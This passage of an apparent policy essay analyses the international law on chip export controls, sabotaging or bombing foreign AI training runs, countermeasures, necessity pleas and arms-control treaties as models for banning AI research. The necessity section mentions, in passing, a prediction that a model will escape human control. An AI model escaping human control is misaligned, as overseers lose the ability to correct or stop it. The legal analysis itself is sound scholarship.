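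Once such a situation exists, the member decides for itself what is necessary, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2019) explains. The only limit is good faith, which requires that the measure be at least a plausible way to protect the security interest. Russia described its interest only vaguely, but the panel found the description "minimally satisfactory" because the emergency was so close to war, according to the Canadian Bar Association.

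This test is much easier to meet than the one for free expression. A chip control doesn't have to be the least restrictive option, and the likelihood that foreign researchers will find a method anyway hardly matters unless it makes the control implausible. Mixed motives may not matter much either. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, a study of the Russian case, finds obvious economic motives for restrictions that the panel accepted.

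According to the same study, panels might demand more when a dispute is further from armed conflict. Later cases suggest panels do set limits. In 2020 a panel applied the TRIPS exception to a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which had cut off relations with Qatar. The panel accepted Saudi measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but it saw no plausible security reason for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes. In 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that an emergency justified tariffs on steel and aluminium.

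American chip controls on China are probably easier to defend than the steel tariffs, because AI chips have military uses. The argument is weaker for chips that only a commercial chatbot company would use. China opened a WTO dispute over the controls in December 2022. But the WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can avoid a binding result by appealing. Controls on rented computing power come under a separate treaty on services, which has similar security exceptions.

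### Sabotaging a foreign training run

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the 193 member states to threaten or use force against one another. The main exceptions are action that the Security Council authorises and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", under Article 51. The United States and China can each veto an authorisation to attack their own laboratories.

Bombing a data centre would be a use of force, and training a model isn't an armed attack that would justify it as self-defence. Some governments, including the American and British ones, claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent. Far fewer accept a right to destroy something that might become dangerous later. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared Iraq would build weapons, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

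Supporters of an exception for AI could argue that a superintelligent system might give its owner a decisive advantage as soon as it worked, so waiting until an attack was imminent would be too late. Israel made a similar argument about the reactor, and the Council didn't accept it. Deterrence may also be unlawful, because the Charter covers threats of force as well as its use. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) advised in 1996 that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government could therefore break the law just by publicly warning that it would bomb a rival's data centres.

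Covert cyber sabotage is harder to classify. Suppose an intelligence agency corrupts a foreign company's training run, which delays the company by three months but damages no equipment. Many governments decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. Sabotage like this probably wouldn't qualify, though destroying thousands of chips probably would. But France said in 2019 that it didn't rule out treating an operation without physical effects as a use of force.

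Even without using force, a state may not coerce another on matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic policy. The ICJ applied this rule against intervention in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The rule normally protects a country's choice to develop AI, but lawyers disagree about what counts as coercion. If it means pressing a government to change its policy, secret sabotage with no demand attached may not qualify. Under a broader definition that includes depriving a government of control over a decision, wrecking an important national project probably counts.

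Governments also disagree about whether an intrusion can be unlawful merely because it violates a country's sovereignty. France thinks a cyber operation that has harmful effects on its territory can be unlawful for this reason. Britain doesn't accept a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations. France could therefore regard the corrupted training run as unlawful even if there was no coercion, while Britain would see a breach only if some other rule applied. International law has no general ban on espionage, so stealing the method may be less risky legally than sabotaging the project that uses it, although the theft would break the target country's own laws.

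A state can sometimes justify an otherwise unlawful act as a countermeasure, a response to another state's breach of international law. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. Its articles aren't a treaty, but courts often treat them as a good account of customary law. The response must aim to make the other state comply, be proportionate to the injury, and be as reversible as possible. It can't involve force. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

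Sabotaging a training run would not qualify as a lawful countermeasure, because countermeasures must respond to a violation and no rule of international law forbids a country to train a powerful model. If two countries had agreed to a limit and one broke it, the other would have a better case for countermeasures. It could suspend chip deliveries that it owed under another agreement, then resume them once the violation stopped. Corrupting a run could also qualify if the company had backups, but permanently destroying the model would be hard to call reversible. The injured state would also have to show that the other government was responsible, either because it directed the company or because it failed to enforce the limit as it had promised.

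States also disagree about the rules for countermeasures. Britain says it doesn't always have to give warning before taking a cyber countermeasure. Estonia believes other countries can take countermeasures to help an injured state, but France has rejected this.

A government might instead plead necessity, which doesn't require an earlier breach. It would have to show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that it didn't seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Necessity can't excuse aggression. In a 1997 dispute over dams on the Danube, the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea partly because the environmental danger was too uncertain. A prediction that a model will escape human control would face the same objection. Rediscovery weakens the plea further, because other laboratories could still use the method after the sabotage.

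### Treaties and countries that don't join them

A treaty on AI research would avoid many of these disputes, but only among its members. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. If the United States and China agreed to ban a training method, a laboratory in a third country could lawfully keep developing it.

The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws prohibiting terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI would need nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto it.

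The main arms-control treaties are the closest models for a research ban. Each combines a prohibition with a promise to protect peaceful science.

| Treaty | What it forbids | Protection for peaceful research | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by states that don't already have them; help from nuclear states | A right to research, produce and use nuclear energy, and to take part in scientific exchange | International inspectors account for nuclear material |
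| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification | Medical and protective work; scientific exchange | No inspectorate |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections |

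None of these treaties contains a general ban on discovering or publishing dangerous knowledge. The biological and chemical treaties restrict work mainly by its purpose, so a laboratory may study a deadly germ to make a vaccine but not a weapon. Judging by purpose works less well for a general training method, because a company could use the same method to improve a medical assistant or a system for attacking networks, and might intend only the first. A treaty that banned the method itself would go further than any of the three.

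The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a laboratory make up to 100 grams a year of the most tightly controlled chemicals for research or medicine without declaring it. A compute threshold would similarly exempt small AI experiments from a ban. But it would limit harm less reliably than a cap on the quantity of a chemical, because a method from a small experiment can later improve a very large model.

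Compliance with the biological treaty has been hard to verify. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme, and negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001. AI research would be at least as easy to hide. All three treaties also let a member withdraw with about three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. A country that left an AI treaty would keep everything its researchers had learned.

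A government that joins a treaty restricting research still has to meet its human-rights obligations. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights concluded that the treaties on illegal drugs, which restrict research on substances such as cannabis, still had to satisfy Article 4. It also said that governments should review the restrictions regularly, because some lacked scientific support. A treaty that banned AI methods would need a similar process for lifting the ban on a method, for example once it was widely known.

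Existing AI treaties don't provide a basis for such a ban. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI generally excludes research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, except where testing could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### Legal position of each measure

The last column of the table rates how unsettled the law is, and not how well the measure would work.

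| Measure | Possible legal basis | Main obstacle | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab keeps its own method secret | Trade-secret protection under TRIPS Article 39 | No claim against an independent discoverer | Low |
| A government bans publication of one method | National-security limits on free expression | Proof that the ban is necessary when others may publish | High |
| A government bans use of a method in large models | Limits on research for the general welfare | Proof that a narrower rule wouldn't work | Medium |
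| A government stops researchers from travelling | National-security limits on free movement | Curbs on whole groups are hard to justify | Medium |
| A government blocks chip exports | GATT Article XXI | A plausible link to military supply or an emergency | Medium |
| Countries ban research by treaty | Consent of the members | Non-members and withdrawals | Low on who is bound, high on the human-rights limits |
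| The Security Council orders all states to restrict research | UN Charter, Chapter VII | Vetoes, and the need to find a threat to peace | Medium |
| A state secretly corrupts a training run | Countermeasure or necessity | Usually no earlier breach and no proven imminent danger | High |
| A state bombs a data centre | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation | No armed attack; vetoes | Low |
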